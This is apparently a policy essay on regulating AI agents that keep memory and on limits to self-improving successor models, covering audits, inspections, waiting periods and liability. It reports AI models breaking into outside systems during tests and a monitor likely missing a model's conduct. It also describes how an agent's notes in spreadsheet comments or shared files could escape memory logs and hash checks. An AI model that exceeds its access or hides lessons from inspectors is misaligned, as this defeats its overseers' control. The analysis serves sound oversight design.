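Searching logs for misconduct is much harder than checking that they are complete. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of their work and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search left out some records in which the model had internet access. Staff discovered the gap while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident. They then scanned about 481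 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out and found no further case as serious.

Anthropic found the fourth incident partly because an outsider had asked for the records, which is a good argument for independent inspection. But an AI reviewer can miss the same problems as the agent it reviews. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

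Some developers now let outsiders work on their premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including METR, evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Such assessors could confirm which weights are in use, but working at the developer's premises would not let them examine the notes that a customer's agent keeps.

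### What an inspector could miss

An agent can store lessons outside its official memory. The accounts-payable agent might type "approved, skip order check" into the comments column of a supplier spreadsheet and read it again a month later. The memory log would have no record of the comment, and the hashes of the weights, instructions and notes would all still match. The agent need not be trying to hide anything, since people also leave themselves reminders in spreadsheet comments.

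An inspector could give the agent the same test invoices twice, once with the company's files as they were on the day of approval and once with today's files. If its decisions differed, that would show that something in the files had changed its behaviour. But many files change for good reasons, such as a new price list, so staff would have to trace each difference to its source. The company could also stop the agent from writing free text in files it later reads, although some jobs consist mainly of writing such text.

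Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to supervise. A person with suitable hardware can retrain one every night without telling anyone. Restrictions that a developer builds in may not last. AISI tested a safeguard for open-weight biology models that relied on leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The safeguard worked but might not withstand further training. AISI also found in mid-2026 that two recent open models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A rule that binds only the leading developers may therefore keep a given capability under inspection for less than a year.

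A regulator has more power over the organisations that use these models. It can require a bank to show what is running its payments, wherever the model came from, even though it cannot find every private copy of an open-weight model. This would not stop a criminal group, which would ignore a restriction on memory anyway.

### Limits on building successor models

Most proposals about AI self-improvement concern recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI that then helps to build something better still. This is different from an agent's learning on the job. An agent that stores invoice layouts is adapting in service without building a successor, and a model with no lasting memory could design its successor within one long task.

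One early statement, which has no legal force, covers both activities. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, agreed on several red lines at a meeting in Beijing. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Read literally, this red line would also forbid an agent from improving its own notes unless a person approved and helped. A change plan gives approval in advance, but it is debatable whether it also provides "assistance".

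US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason in November 2026, argued that the bill would cover systems already in use. A ban on traits applies however a system acquired them, so freezing a model would not exempt it. An agent that learned in service could fall under the ban as soon as it developed a listed trait, possibly without its operator noticing. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

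Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a delay to a ban. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes a speed limit on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei notes that AI companies have long used their models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and he wants a line somewhere between such jobs and models that build their successors without human involvement.

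Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Neither version restricts agent memory, so a new model could serve customers and keep notes on their work during the wait.

The delay would slow AI progress only modestly, because researchers would keep using the previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other, and Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty.

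The wait may be more useful as time for testing. In 60 days, 1,000 copies of a model could complete about 43 million two-minute tasks, but only 8,000 week-long tasks. If none of the long tasks failed, the result would support a failure rate below about one in 2,700. annawang expects the more capable models to have problems that short tests rarely reveal, including with memory and long tasks, and suggests starting with ten days and possibly increasing to 90.

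annawang's scheme has a gap where self-improvement and adaptation in service overlap. The auditor receives a hash of the weights, which would have stayed the same while the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code. To close the gap, developers would also have to file the agent's code and stored notes, and repeat the wait after a large gain in ability from any source.

Companies already follow some rules of their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors most uses, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also calls for structured safety documents before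 any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The stage reviews resemble aviation's approval of successive versions, except that the developer reviews its own model. They apply to the model before a customer's agent has written any notes. EU rules go a little further. They require OpenAI to revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But OpenAI may have no way of knowing what an agent has learned inside one company's files.

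### Reasons to comply

Competition gives developers a reason to avoid restrictions that their rivals ignore. Safeguards also use resources, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing load. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise.

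Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety measure to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the measure. He is describing his own company's strategy and offers no figures. This also depends on people noticing the measure. A job candidate may care whether a developer lets outsiders inspect its models, but is less likely to ask how long its invoicing agent keeps notes.

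Liability more directly affects the companies that use agents. Suppose that each year a restriction on memory prevents five wrong payments of $5,000 each and costs $15,000 in lost productivity. A company that bears its own losses gains $10,000 by complying. If its bank or suppliers bear the losses, the company saves $15,000 by leaving the agent unrestricted.

Courts and legislators have begun to settle who is liable when AI systems cause harm. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice its website's chatbot gave a passenger, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, requires judges to consider any ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether a product was defective. That gives manufacturers a strong reason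 to limit such learning, or at least to record it. But the directive covers only injuries to people and damage to their property or data, so a company that paid a fraudster could not use it to recover the money.

Insurers could respond to liability by setting detailed requirements for the agents they cover. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies using the same fixed agent can pool their claims to estimate its failure rate, much as engineers pool evidence from a fleet of identical aircraft. If every agent has learned something different, past claims are a poorer guide to future failures, so the insurer might charge more, insist on a change plan or refuse cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company that cannot insure an agent may decide not to use it for payments, or may use it anyway and bear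 the risk itself.

Large buyers can impose conditions without waiting for a law. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require shops that handle card data to meet a common security standard, and enforce it through contracts. A government department or a bank could likewise refuse any agent that lacks a tamper-evident memory log. Suppliers would probably then include the log for all customers, because maintaining two versions costs more.

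These pressures work best when a failure can be traced and its cost can be covered, as with most wrong payments. They are much weaker for successor models. No developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe caused by a self-improving system, and insurers lack the data to price the risk. The first company to build a better model could also earn a great deal. Limits on building successors therefore depend more on laws that bind every developer and on agreements between governments.

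### A general rule or a narrow one

The best reason to restrict memory in every agent is that lessons from harmless work can affect dangerous work, as Shao and colleagues' programming experiment showed. General-purpose agents also move between jobs, so one that books meetings in the morning may approve invoices in the afternoon with the same notes. If the rule applied only to high-stakes uses, companies would argue over which tasks counted, and some would label theirs to avoid it. A rule that every agent's memory must be read-only unless its operator has a tested change plan is simple to state and leaves less room for relabelling.

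A general rule would also cover millions of agents that can do little harm. A student's writing assistant, for example, would need a change plan before it could remember a preferred spelling. Regulators could inspect only a tiny fraction of such agents. If most people ignored the rule without consequence, operators of dangerous systems might take it less seriously too. Researchers would also have fewer low-risk uses to learn from.

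A narrow rule would apply where a serious mistake could injure people, move large sums or disrupt essential services. Banks, hospitals and power companies already keep records and answer to regulators, so inspectors would know which organisations to inspect. A change plan would cost little compared with the losses it might prevent. Some of these jobs are also repetitive enough for developers to practise them before release, which limits the loss of capability.

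It is difficult to draw a boundary that companies cannot easily avoid. A regulator could base it on an agent's permissions instead of its name. Any agent that can pay more than $10,000 without human approval, change a prescription or switch off part of a power grid would need a change plan, even if its operator calls it a scheduling assistant. Inspectors can read these permissions in the software that grants them.

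The regulator would also have to stop unrestricted agents from passing notes to restricted ones. An unrestricted assistant might learn that a supplier's invoices never need an order number and write this in a shared file, where the restricted accounts-payable agent would find it. Under a narrow rule, the restricted agent could use text from other agents only after that text had passed the same tests as its own notes.
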